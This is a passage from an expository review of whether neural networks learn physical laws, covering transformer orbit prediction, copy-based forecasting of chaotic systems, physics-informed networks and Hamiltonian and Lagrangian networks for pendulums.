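where m_D is the copy trained on dataset D, E_D is the average over datasets, ℓ is a measure of error, and h is any permitted conversion of one answer into the other. In the experiment on planets, the only permitted conversion left the answer unchanged and ℓ was the squared error. I was therefore minus the average squared gap between the two answers. If the network generalizes as the oracle does, a plot of its values against the oracle's lies on a 45-degree line.

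An ordinary probe in interpretability research is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. Such probes may recover several rival descriptions of the system's state without showing which one the network uses. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem by examining only the network's behavior, but researchers must still specify the state they are testing for.

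### Accurate orbits, poor forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of symbols, or tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next one. On solar systems outside the training set, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the coordinates (R² above 0.9999), so the typical error was below 1% of their spread.

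The simulation omitted the planets' pull on one another because it is small next to the sun's. Each planet therefore repeats the same ellipse. The motion is regular, not chaotic, and Kepler's rule holds exactly for all the training data.

Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets for the probe, each with 100 examples whose answers were linear functions of the Newtonian state. The results lay far from the 45-degree line. The fine-tuned copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

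They also tested whether the network could predict force. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = G m₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force vectors at the remaining points poorly. A simple nearest-neighbor method that used the true state did well with the same labels, so the examples contained enough information to predict the force.

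They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they ran the search on the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law every time.

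Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but the formulas are weak evidence for this. Three of the five are a cosine of a sine or cosine, which can only vary between 0.54 and 1. Over the range of orbit sizes in the training data, from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun, the true force changes by a factor of nearly 20,000 from distance alone, so a formula that varies by less than a factor of two can hardly be an alternative law of gravity. The force predictions were bad, and they probably had no simple relation to the masses and the distance, in which case the search returned whatever fitted the noise slightly better than a constant.

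A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network had little chance of learning the masses from positions. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two labeled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data for the force-law test, enough to determine the constant factor m₁m₂. They also pretrained a network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it an easier version of the probe. The results were again poor, and the symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

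Their experiments on the board game Othello suggest that such a network may instead learn only about as much of the state as its training task requires. They took a network that predicted legal moves well and fine-tuned it to output the board. It often output the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the true board. By the same reasoning, a network that only has to predict positions on ellipses needs to represent the ellipse and the planet's place on it, but not a force.

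### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context length

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that this failure came from the design of the experiment rather than from a general limit of transformers. They found that the network lacked smoothness in space, stability over long rollouts and locality in time.

The lack of smoothness came from the tokens. Training starts with a random vector for each of the 7,000 bins, so neighboring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the network Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only partly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its vector had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of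 space can't compute the distance to the sun, and so can't compute the force.

In tests on simple sine waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V roughly as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33).

By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. The argument from the map is not conclusive, though. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store positions in a nonlinear form, and that it must represent them fairly precisely somewhere to predict them so well.

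Giving the network plain numbers instead of tokens avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors built up during rollouts until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better forecasts than tokens at every training set size.

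Even then, the network did not become Newtonian. For that, Liu and colleagues had to limit how far back it could look. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration a from its present position, and for a short time step Δt the next position r follows from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

They therefore trained networks with different context lengths (the number of past positions available as input) and fitted linear probes for the force and the ellipse's parameters. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

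| Context length | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network encoded the force precisely when its context was short and the orbit's ellipse precisely when its context was long. Networks with long contexts made better forecasts. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. So in this case, training for accuracy alone would favor Kepler's ellipse over the force.

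These orbits were also regular, and simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues. Each recording had one planet, and the sun had the same mass in all of them. The constant mass helps the short-context network a great deal. If the mass varies between systems, as it did in the original experiment, two positions don't determine the next one. A network would need at least a third position to infer the mass, so one with a context of two could not forecast accurately, whatever it had learned.

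The high score for force is also less surprising than it looks. Once the last two positions are known, the formula above needs only the acceleration, so any network that predicts well from two positions has to compute something equivalent to it. The probes don't establish that the network uses the force they read, and a network with a readable force might still fail the inductive bias probe. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network could cope with radically unfamiliar situations, but their experiments do not test this. The designers also supplied physical knowledge themselves when they limited the context.

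Their results suggest another explanation for the original failure. Given the sun's mass, a planet's position and velocity can be calculated from its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa, so Kepler's description and Newton's contain the same information. But the made-up answers in the orbital probe were linear functions of the Newtonian state. They would be complicated functions of the Keplerian description, and 100 examples might not be enough to learn one. A network with a perfect Keplerian description could therefore do badly on the probe. Poor results are evidence against a Newtonian description, but they don't show that the network has only a collection of unrelated rules.

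### Forecasting chaos by copying

Chaotic trajectories never repeat exactly, so no closed curve can forecast them. They do return close to earlier states, however, and this makes a different shortcut possible. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned it into an explicit algorithm after observing that Chronos, the general-purpose time-series transformer, often forecasts chaotic systems by copying from its input. The algorithm has no trained parameters:

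1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of D values, leaving out those that overlap with the last D, and find the closest match.
3. Copy everything that followed the match, up to the end of the context, and use it as the forecast.
4. If the forecast needs to be longer, repeat the copied stretch.

Suppose the context is 5, 8, 6, 2, 1, 3, 7, 4, 5, 7 and D is 2. The last two values are 5 and 7. The closest earlier pair is 5 and 8, at a distance of 1, and the next closest is 3 and 7, at a distance of 2. The pair 5 and 8 was followed by 6, 2, 1, 3, 7, 4, 5, 7, so these values are the forecast for the next eight steps. The forecast then repeats from 6.

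Zhang and Gilpin compared this procedure with DynaMix, Chronos and four other pretrained models on 135 chaotic systems. Each method received 512 points of context, about 17 Lyapunov times, and had to forecast the next ten Lyapunov times. Parroting had smaller errors than all six models and most closely matched how often the true system visits each region. It needed about a millionth of Chronos's computation. The table gives results for most of the models on data with 0.1% noise. The valid prediction time is how long a forecast stays within an error tolerance.

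| Method | Valid prediction time, in Lyapunov times | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time |
|---|---|---|
| Parroting | 2.17 | 0.233 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.440 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 |

Parroting also did well on heart recordings, measured electronic circuits, a simulated turbulent wake and a set of coupled oscillators. It was the only method to rank in the top three on every task and measure, although another model, Moirai, had slightly smaller errors on the wake.

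Zhang and Gilpin left Panda out of their comparison, although it had beaten Chronos on unfamiliar systems in its designers' tests. They also had every method forecast each variable separately, so DynaMix could not use the relations between variables. Chronos did better than parroting when contexts were short, so it must also use other methods, such as continuing a local trend. But Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a model that does worse than parroting has arguably failed to learn the physics.

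It isn't surprising that a transformer would learn to copy, because transformers trained on text develop parts called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads together would match longer stretches, and that this could explain why models trained on language can forecast time series.

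A forecast made by copying can also pass some tests of long-run behavior. A forecast that repeats a fixed stretch is periodic, so over an infinite time it can't have a positive Lyapunov exponent. But researchers have to estimate exponents from finite forecasts, and in a long copied stretch, nearby states separate as they do in the original recording. Zhang and Gilpin point out that the estimate approaches the true exponent when the context is long enough. A positive exponent estimated from a forecast, as in Lai and colleagues' work on Panda, is therefore weaker evidence than one calculated from a network's slopes.

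### How much context copying needs

The accuracy of copying depends on how close the best match is, and this depends on the length of the context and the dimension of the attractor. If L points are spread over an attractor of dimension d, the number of them within a small distance ε of a given point is proportional to Lεᵈ. The nearest one lies at roughly the distance where this number reaches one, so

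ε ∝ L^(−1/d).

The one-step error shrinks at the same rate. For d, Zhang and Gilpin use the correlation dimension, which need not be a whole number. It measures how fast the number of pairs of points within a given distance of each other grows as that distance increases. Across the 135 systems, the measured rates agreed well with this prediction (rank correlation of about 0.85).

Halving the error takes four times as much context on a two-dimensional attractor and about 1,000 times as much on a ten-dimensional one. Forecast length improves even more slowly because errors grow exponentially. Ten times the context adds only 2.3/d Lyapunov times, where d is the attractor's dimension, or a little over one Lyapunov time if d is two.

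This rule can be used to check whether copying could explain the best results in Gilpin's earlier benchmark, in which networks trained on 1,000 points from a single system stayed accurate for an average of 14 Lyapunov times. On a two-dimensional attractor, and ignoring constant factors, copying would need a context of more than a trillion points to stay accurate that long. Gilpin's error measure was lenient, but copying would need about a million points even for seven Lyapunov times. The networks must therefore have learned to fill the gaps between recorded states much better than copying does. This makes the case for shortcuts stronger for pretrained models that forecast from a short context than for networks trained on a single system.

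### DynaBase, a forecaster with two parameters

Parroting follows one old stretch of data to its end. A slightly better rule is to look for a new match at every step. In *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) arrived at a model of this kind by gradually simplifying DynaMix, the 10,000-parameter network that preserves long-run statistics on unfamiliar systems. The simplified model does as well as DynaMix.

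They first made the experts and the part that weights them fully linear. The simplified network did better than the original on 54 test systems. The median mismatch of visited regions fell from 3.80 to 2.85 and the ten-step error from 0.35 to 0.23. They then replaced the comparison with the whole context by a search for the single closest context point. Finally, they required that rotating, reflecting or shifting the coordinates should make no difference to the forecast. The result, DynaBase, has only two free parameters, α and β:

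z(t + 1) = αz(t) + βc + (1 − α − β)c⁺.

Here z is the current state, c is the closest point in the context, and c⁺ is the point that came after c in the recording. If the data contain no noise, a state that coincides with a context point should move exactly to that point's successor. This requires β = −α, which leaves one parameter:

z(t + 1) = c⁺ + α(z(t) − c).

At each step, the forecast finds the recorded point c closest to the current state z, takes the next recorded point c⁺, and adds α times the gap between z and c. For example, if z is 10.5, c is 10 and c⁺ is 12, then the next state is 12 when α is 0, 12.5 when α is 1, and 12.505 when α is 1.01.

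When α is 0, the state jumps onto the recording and stays there. Replacing each point with a stretch of D successive values then gives exactly the parroting algorithm. When α is 1, the gap between the state and the recording stays the same, so the forecast runs parallel to the recording. When α is above 1, the gap grows until another recorded point is closer, and the forecast then follows that point instead. The forecast is chaotic if the arrangement of the recorded points keeps the motion bounded. Hemmer and colleagues prove that such arrangements exist and that parroting can't produce chaos, whatever the context.

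The best value of α depends on the training objective. Fitting it to minimize the one-step error gave a value below 1 for most of the 54 systems, so the forecasts settled towards the recording. Fitting it to match the regions visited in a long rollout gave a median of about 1.01. The largest Lyapunov exponents from the rollout fit had a correlation of about 0.90 with the true ones, compared with 0.18 for the one-step fit. This agrees with the earlier evidence that one-step training doesn't guarantee the right long-run behavior, and shows the effect in a model simple enough to analyze by hand.

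Because the best α was similar across systems, Hemmer and colleagues also fixed it in advance at 1.006, a value estimated from other systems. They then had nothing to fit to a new system, and the forecasts were still comparable to those of networks trained on each system. With α fixed, differences between the systems' forecasts must come entirely from their recordings.

DynaBase doesn't follow the true law even on the attractor. Between switches from one recorded point to another, it multiplies small displacements by the same factor α in every direction, which the Lorenz system does not do. Yet it gets the visited regions about right, so a model can score well on this benchmark without having the right slopes.

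The success of DynaBase also weakens the case that DynaMix infers laws from its context. It does not prove that DynaMix works by looking up neighbors, since a simpler model can match a network's scores while working differently. Unlike parroting, DynaMix can forecast from new starting states of a system it has seen in its context.

DynaBase itself has trouble when a forecast starts away from the recorded motion. Hemmer and colleagues show this with the Selkov system, a non-chaotic two-variable model that settles into a cycle. They gave DynaBase a recording of the cycle and started the forecast at a point off it. With α at 0, the forecast jumped straight onto the cycle, and with α at 1, it never approached the cycle. Adding a short recording of the system's true approach to the cycle and refitting α improved the forecast, but it was still not accurate.

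### Solving the right equations from the wrong start

Shortcuts can also appear when the law of motion is part of the training. A physics-informed neural network learns a single trajectory from the equations, without any recordings. It takes a time t as input and outputs the state u(t), and training minimizes a sum of two penalties:

|u(0) − u₀|² + (w/N) Σ |R(tᵢ)|².

The first term is the error in the starting state u₀. In the second term, R(tᵢ) is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equations of motion at time tᵢ, N is the number of time points checked, and w is a weight.

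Steger, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2022), in *How PINNs Cheat*, trained physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) on the chaotic motion of a frictionless double pendulum. The networks consistently found trajectories that obeyed the equations but began from a slightly different state than the one they were given. Because the motion is chaotic, this difference ruined the forecast. The networks also failed to respond to small changes in the given starting state.

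The networks' trajectories were smoother than the correct one and oscillated more slowly. Steger and colleagues suggest that the networks end up with a small penalty at the start because the resulting trajectory is easier to learn. In their first experiments, splitting the time span into shorter pieces and reweighting the penalties reduced the problem. Shorter pieces probably help because they leave less time for a shifted start to lead to an easier trajectory.

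Later work found a related problem at fixed points, the states in which a system stays at rest. A pendulum at rest satisfies its equations, so a network can remove most of the penalty by predicting that the system moves to such a state and stays there. Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, showed that when the time span is long or the system starts near a fixed point, these wrong solutions can have a lower penalty than the right one. Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, proposed an extra training term to steer networks away from unstable fixed points.

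*FP64 is All You Need* (2025) instead attributes some failures of these networks to low numerical precision, which makes a common optimization method stop too early, and reports that double precision removed the failures on partial differential equations. If the same were true of the double pendulum, the shifted starts would be a fault of the optimizer rather than a solution that the penalties favor. The tendency toward smooth, slow trajectories fits Steger and colleagues' account better, but they offer that account as a hypothesis. Repeating their experiment in double precision would be a simple way to test it.

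### If a shortcut works on every tested system

Parroting and DynaBase do well on dozens of chaotic systems, and Kepler's ellipses are exact for every orbit in the planetary experiments, so it may be unfair to call them shortcuts. The label is hard to justify on an attractor, because as the context grows, the closest recorded state gets closer to the current one, and its successor gets closer to the true next state. With unlimited noise-free data, looking up the successor would give the exact law of motion on the attractor, as a table instead of an equation.

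Physical laws and shortcuts differ in how well they handle a change in something that was constant in the data. If a second heavy planet joins the system, Newton's law needs one more term, but the ellipse is wrong. If a parameter of the Lorenz system changes, the equations need one new number, but every entry in the table is out of date. The table also has no entries for states away from the attractor. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the range of conditions over which someone claims it holds. Parroting is a reasonable way to continue a long, stationary recording, but it is a shortcut if someone presents its forecasts as evidence of a general law.

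Testing a model on more systems of the same kind can't expose a shortcut if copying from the context works on all of them. Zhang and Gilpin ask for tests that a model can't pass by copying, such as inferring a parameter that the recording doesn't show directly, or forecasting a type of motion that the system has not yet entered.

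## The view that physical structure must be built in

Some researchers respond to failures like these by building part of the physics into the network. They design it to obey a physical principle, such as the conservation of energy, whatever its weights, and let it learn the rest in training. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) argue in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* that an ordinary network learns only approximate physics from data, which generally keeps it from learning exact laws.

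The smoothness and short context that Liu and colleagues gave their transformer are milder measures that make a physical solution easier to learn but don't guarantee that the model learns one. Attempts to learn Hamiltonian mechanics with machine learning go back to the 1990s, according to *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022), but current work mostly builds on two designs, from 2019 and 2020.

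### A network that outputs an energy

An ordinary network for the double pendulum takes in the four numbers of the state and outputs their four rates of change. A Hamiltonian network takes in the two angles q and the two momenta p and outputs a single number, H(q, p). The motion follows from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

These are Hamilton's equations. If H is the pendulum's true energy, they are equivalent to its usual equations of motion. Training minimizes the mismatch between these slopes and the recorded rates of change,

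|∂H/∂p − dq/dt|² + |∂H/∂q + dp/dt|².

The learned H stays constant along every trajectory of the network, because by the chain rule

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

Nothing in this derivation depends on the data. A network with random, untrained weights conserves its H just as well as a trained one, apart from small errors in the numerical solver. A constant H is therefore no evidence that H is correct. Suppose that training on small swings, with unit masses and lengths, produced

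H = ½p₁² − p₁p₂ + p₂² + gθ₁² + ½gθ₂².

This is the energy of the linear small-swing equations, which fail for large swings. The network would still conserve it perfectly at any amplitude.

The form also guarantees that a cloud of starting states keeps the same volume, so the network's Lyapunov exponents sum to zero, like those of the frictionless pendulum. The network still has to learn the size of the positive exponent from the data.

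Greydanus and colleagues tested the design mainly on regular motion: a mass on a spring, a single pendulum and two bodies in nearly circular orbits. On the spring and the pendulum, the Hamiltonian network fitted the data about as well as an ordinary one, but the energy of its predicted motion stayed close to the true value while the ordinary network's drifted. The Hamiltonian network also did better on three bodies, whose motion is chaotic, but the researchers considered those results preliminary.

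### The momenta have to be right

Hamilton's equations hold only if p is the momentum that corresponds to the coordinate q. In a double pendulum, each momentum depends on both velocities and the angle between the rods, but recordings usually contain only angles and velocities. In *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020), Choudhary, Lindner and colleagues gave a Hamiltonian network velocities instead of momenta. It failed more badly than an ordinary network on a double pendulum's back-and-forth swings, which may be regular or chaotic depending on their energy.

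A short calculation shows why. With velocities v in place of momenta, the first of Hamilton's equations requires ∂H/∂v = v. H must then be ½v₁² + ½v₂² + V(θ₁, θ₂) for some function V, and the second equation makes the accelerations −∂V/∂θ₁ and −∂V/∂θ₂. But the pendulum's true accelerations also depend on its velocities, so no V can fit them. Even in tiny swings, where that dependence disappears, the accelerations for unit lengths are

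θ₁″ = −2gθ₁ + gθ₂ and θ₂″ = 2gθ₁ − 2gθ₂.

If both came from one V, the coefficient of θ₂ in the first would equal the coefficient of θ₁ in the second, but one is g and the other is 2g. No setting of the weights can represent this motion, so more data would not help.

Choudhary and colleagues solved the problem by adding a second network that converts angles and velocities into suitable inputs for the first. Puiggros and Phani, whose learned momenta differed from the textbook ones but described the same motion, use a similar arrangement. A network produces p from q and q′, and the chain rule gives its rate of change,

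dp/dt = (∂p/∂q)q′ + (∂p/∂q′)q″,

so training requires accelerations but no momenta. The learned momenta were almost exactly linear in the velocities, as the textbook ones are, although nothing in the design of the double-pendulum network required this.

The experiment provides little evidence about chaos because the test releases had so little energy. The fastest training states had about 28 joules, enough for chaos, but a pendulum with that much energy soon swings beyond the 49 degrees covered in training.

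### A network that outputs a Lagrangian

A Lagrangian network avoids momenta altogether. Its output is the Lagrangian L(q, q′), usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For the double pendulum with unit masses and lengths,

L = θ₁′² + ½θ₂′² + θ₁′θ₂′ cos D + g(2 cos θ₁ + cos θ₂),

and the motion follows from the Euler-Lagrange equation,

d/dt (∂L/∂q′) = ∂L/∂q.

A physicist would work this out on paper, but a network has no formula to expand. Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, therefore compute it numerically. Since ∂L/∂q′ changes with both q and q′, the chain rule turns the left side into Mq″ + Cq′. Here M is the Hessian of L in the velocities, meaning its matrix of second derivatives, and C contains the mixed derivatives in angles and velocities. Solving for the acceleration gives

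q″ = M⁻¹(∂L/∂q − Cq′).

Training compares this acceleration with the true one. The quantity E = q′·(∂L/∂q′) − L is again constant along the network's trajectories for any choice of weights.

Physicists call M the mass matrix. For this double pendulum its rows are (2, cos D) and (cos D, 1), and its determinant, 2 − cos² D, lies between 1 and 2, so M always has an inverse. The matrix from a half-trained network may not have one. If its determinant comes close to zero, the predicted accelerations and the corrections to the weights become enormous.

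Cranmer and colleagues trained their Lagrangian network and an ordinary one on accelerations at 600,000 random states of a double pendulum. The final losses were almost equal, at 0.073 and 0.074. But in 100-step forecasts from 40 random starting states, many of them probably chaotic, the Lagrangian network's energy error averaged 0.4% of the maximum potential energy, while the ordinary network's averaged 8%.

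Two networks with equal losses can differ so much in energy because their errors accumulate differently. In an ordinary network, each step can add or remove a little energy, and these changes can add up. In a structured network, the learned energy H stays constant, so the error in the true energy E after time t is

E(t) − E(0) = [E(t) − H(t)] − [E(0) − H(0)].

The error depends only on the gap between E and H at the start and at the current state, so it can't build up over time as long as the rollout stays where the network has learned the energy well.

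That condition is harder to meet in a chaotic system. A chaotic trajectory covers more of the state space than a regular one, so it is more likely to reach states where the learned H is inaccurate. *Simplifying Hamiltonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks via Explicit Constraints*, by Finzi, Wang and Wilson (2020), reports results that fit this account. Every network tested roughly conserved the true energy of a single pendulum, whose motion is regular. On chaotic chains of three and five pendulums, the Hamiltonian network, the Lagrangian network and the neural ODE all soon failed to conserve it. Networks that also had the fixed rod lengths built in did better on every system.

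### Steadier training

Hamzaogullari and Ozakin (2026), in *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks*, added a penalty to the training loss for negative eigenvalues of the mass matrix M, which ordinary mechanics rules out because they would mean negative kinetic energy in some direction. They also started the network with an extra velocity-squared term that makes M invertible, and changed the activation function, input scaling and range of training angles.

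The penalty lowered the average loss on the double pendulum by 96.6%, and two of the four training runs without it failed to produce a network usable for forecasts. The best network reached a loss of 0.0152, compared with 0.073 for Cranmer and colleagues, and used a tenth as many training states as they did. The comparison across papers is only approximate because the pendulum's accelerations grow with the square of its speed, so the loss depends on the range of speeds in the data.

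The network's inputs still had to be kept within the training range. During a rollout, a rod can turn over several times, which takes its angle beyond that range. Hamzaogullari and Ozakin convert such angles back to values between 0 and 360 degrees before each prediction, to avoid what they call catastrophic errors. A Lagrangian form guarantees conservation, but it doesn't ensure that the network gives the same prediction for 370 degrees as for 10 degrees, which is the same position.

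Hamzaogullari and Ozakin also trained a network on the triple pendulum. Three of the four test trajectories were chaotic, and the network's predictions for these diverged from the true motion fairly quickly. The researchers argue that this is not a limitation of the network, because numerical solutions of the exact equations also diverge from one another. That argument is fair for errors in position but not for errors in energy, because the exact equations conserve energy on both regular and chaotic trajectories. The energy error was 0.58% on the regular trajectory and 19% on a chaotic one, and the 19% must come from the learned Lagrangian or the numerical solver.

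Other researchers avoid the instability by fixing more of the form in advance. *Learned Lagrangian Models of PDEs via Euler-Lagrange Residual Minimization* (2026) uses a general network for its other systems but a more restricted Lagrangian for the double pendulum, to keep training simple. A common restriction is

L = ½q′ᵀM(q)q′ − V(q),

in which the network outputs a mass matrix with only positive eigenvalues and a potential energy V, both depending only on the angles. This suits pendulums and robot arms but excludes some other systems. Cranmer and colleagues chose the general form partly because the kinetic energy of a particle near the speed of light is not a simple square of its velocity.

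### Many Lagrangians describe the same motion

Hamzaogullari and Ozakin report that their network learned the textbook Lagrangian of the double pendulum, up to a constant factor, and support this with plots of the Lagrangian and of the determinant of M. Training did not require this result, because it compares only accelerations, and different Lagrangians can give the same accelerations.

Multiplying L by a constant multiplies both sides of the Euler-Lagrange equation by that constant, so the motion stays the same. Adding the time derivative of any function of the angles to L doesn't change the motion either. For example, θ₁′ cos θ₁ is the time derivative of sin θ₁, and adding it to L adds −θ₁′ sin θ₁ to both sides. It also changes the first momentum from p₁ to p₁ + cos θ₁, which is one reason the momenta that Puiggros and Phani's network learned need not match the textbook ones.

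Other alternative Lagrangians have a different conserved quantity. In small swings, the pendulum's motion is a sum of two independent oscillations. If L₁ and L₂ are their Lagrangians and E₁ and E₂ are their energies, then aL₁ + bL₂ gives the correct motion for any nonzero numbers a and b. Its conserved quantity is aE₁ + bE₂, which is proportional to the total energy only if a equals b. A network trained only on small swings could therefore forecast them perfectly while learning the wrong formula for the energy. If b were negative, one oscillation would have negative kinetic energy, which the 2026 penalty rules out.

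Larger swings remove much of this freedom because they couple the two oscillations, so E₁ and E₂ are no longer separately constant. Every alternative Lagrangian requires its own conserved quantity, and strongly chaotic motion conserves little besides the total energy and functions of it. Chaos therefore probably makes the Lagrangian easier to identify, even though it makes forecasting harder.

A match between the learned Lagrangian and the textbook one is therefore only modest evidence that a network has found the physics. The match may come partly from the wide range of training states and partly from the design, since the starting term and the penalty both favor a Lagrangian with an ordinary kinetic energy. It helps in reading the energy off the network, but a network with a different Lagrangian and the same accelerations would predict the motion just as accurately.

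*Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, by Seabourne and Cicirello, includes a proof that, for the restricted form above, M is unique and V is unique up to a constant if one knows exactly how the system responds to every applied force in every state. Unforced motion leaves at least the overall scale of M and V undetermined. For example, a double pendulum swings the same way if the mass of both bobs is doubled, so one has to apply a known force to detect the change.

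### When friction makes the assumption false

Greydanus and colleagues trained their network on measurements of a single real pendulum, which lost energy. The network instead kept the energy roughly constant, which they call a fundamental limitation of the design.

Seabourne and Cicirello keep the restricted Lagrangian and add a friction force, −D(q, q′)q′, where a second network outputs the matrix D. They construct D so that all its eigenvalues are positive. The learned energy then changes at the rate

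dE/dt = −q′ᵀDq′,

which is negative whenever the pendulum moves. The friction force is zero when the pendulum is at rest, so it can't take over the role of gravity, which acts at rest as well. An unrestricted extra force could take over everything. The Lagrangian could shrink to a trivial one with M equal to the identity matrix and V equal to zero, and the force network would then supply all the accelerations, like an ordinary network.

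They compared four networks on a simulated double pendulum, with friction ranging from zero to twice that of a real pendulum in their laboratory. The motion starts out chaotic, but any friction eventually brings the pendulum to rest. A forecast counts as diverged when its angle for the lower rod is off by 180 degrees. The table gives averages at the realistic friction level and the results from measurements of the real pendulum.

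| Network | Time to divergence, simulated | Mean squared energy error, simulated | Time to divergence, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian with restricted friction | 4.16 s | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ J² | 1.75 s |
| Lagrangian with unrestricted force | 3.88 s | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ J² | 1.64 s |
| Neural ODE, without built-in mechanics | 3.28 s | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ J² | 1.48 s |
| Lagrangian without friction | 1.59 s | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ J² | 1.51 s |

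Without friction in the simulation, the conservative Lagrangian network did about as well as the other two Lagrangian networks. With friction at 5% of the realistic level, it lost its advantage and tied with the neural ODE for worst. Seabourne and Cicirello say that friction at this level is one 50,000th of the gravitational torque, but the masses and friction values they list suggest it is closer to one part in a few thousand, which is still very little. At the realistic level, the conservative network's energy error was 76 times that of the neural ODE, which has no built-in guarantee that energy is conserved.

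The same happened on a non-chaotic task, computing the motor torques of an industrial robot arm. The conservative network explained 57.5% of the variation, less than the 62.0% explained by a simple linear model. The network with restricted friction explained 88.8%, hardly more than the 88.1% explained by an ordinary network.

### Longer forecasts, stability or energy

On the measured double pendulum, the best structured network's forecasts lasted 18% longer than the neural ODE's. In the simulation they lasted 27% longer, and the true advantage may be larger because the tests stopped after five seconds. These gains are modest, but forecast length grows only with the logarithm of accuracy. If errors grew at a rate of 5 per second, for example, the extra 0.27 seconds on the measured pendulum would correspond to an initial error about four times smaller.

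The improvement in energy error is clearer. In the simulation, the network with restricted friction had a mean squared error in energy about 30% of the neural ODE's. On the measured pendulum the ratio was about 40%, but both networks in that comparison were structured, so it supports the restriction on friction rather than Lagrangian structure itself. In Cranmer and colleagues' frictionless simulation, structure made almost no difference to the fit but reduced the energy error twentyfold.

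The form also guarantees a kind of stability when there is no outside force. The learned energy of the network with restricted friction can then only fall, so its forecasts can't become unstable as a few of the neural ODE's did, even in unfamiliar states. But they may still be wrong there. Where the data were sparse, the network tended to overestimate friction, which would make its pendulum slow down too soon.

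### Whether this counts as learning

Designers build energy conservation into a Hamiltonian network, and the network learns which function of the state to conserve. Evidence that it has learned the right function must come from comparing that function with the true energy, or the predicted accelerations with the true ones. Building conservation in therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary network can discover it from data.

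The experiments partly support the claim that networks need built-in physical structure. An ordinary network is very unlikely to conserve energy exactly, and its small errors can accumulate. But built-in structure doesn't always improve results, since the neural ODE beat the conservative network once the simulation included realistic friction. The amount of data matters too. The training set for the measured double pendulum had only five recordings of 11.7 seconds each, so the result on that system fits Gilpin's finding that some physics-based methods do comparatively well when data are scarce.

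Choosing the form also requires knowledge of the system. Because a Hamiltonian network preserves volume, it can't represent the Lorenz system in its usual three variables. Seabourne and Cicirello's network allows attractors, but without an outside force its motion always dies away, so it can't sustain the Lorenz system's chaotic motion either. Someone who has only a recording from an unknown source may not know which constraint fits the system. Fitting explicit equations has a similar problem, because someone must choose which terms to allow.

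With the right form, a network can predict motion correctly at speeds outside its training data. In the restricted Lagrangian, M and V depend only on the angles. If a network learns both correctly at a given pair of angles from slow motion, it also gives the right accelerations there at higher speeds. An ordinary network has no built-in structure that would make its predictions correct at those speeds. Göring and colleagues' theorem on unseen basins also concerns networks without suitable built-in structure. But the form does not determine the potential energy V at unseen angles, so a Lagrangian network trained on small swings can still be wrong about a rod that points straight up.

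## Whether a quantity decoded from a network is one it uses

Designers build an energy into Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks. To find out whether an ordinary forecasting network has one too, researchers record its activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input, and try to calculate the energy from them. They often succeed, but activations can contain information that has no effect on the network's predictions. Some researchers conclude from a successful calculation that the network has learned about energy. To check whether the network uses the energy, researchers also change the activations and see whether the predictions change.

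### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe estimates a quantity φ from the activations h of one layer by the formula

φ̂ = w·h + b.

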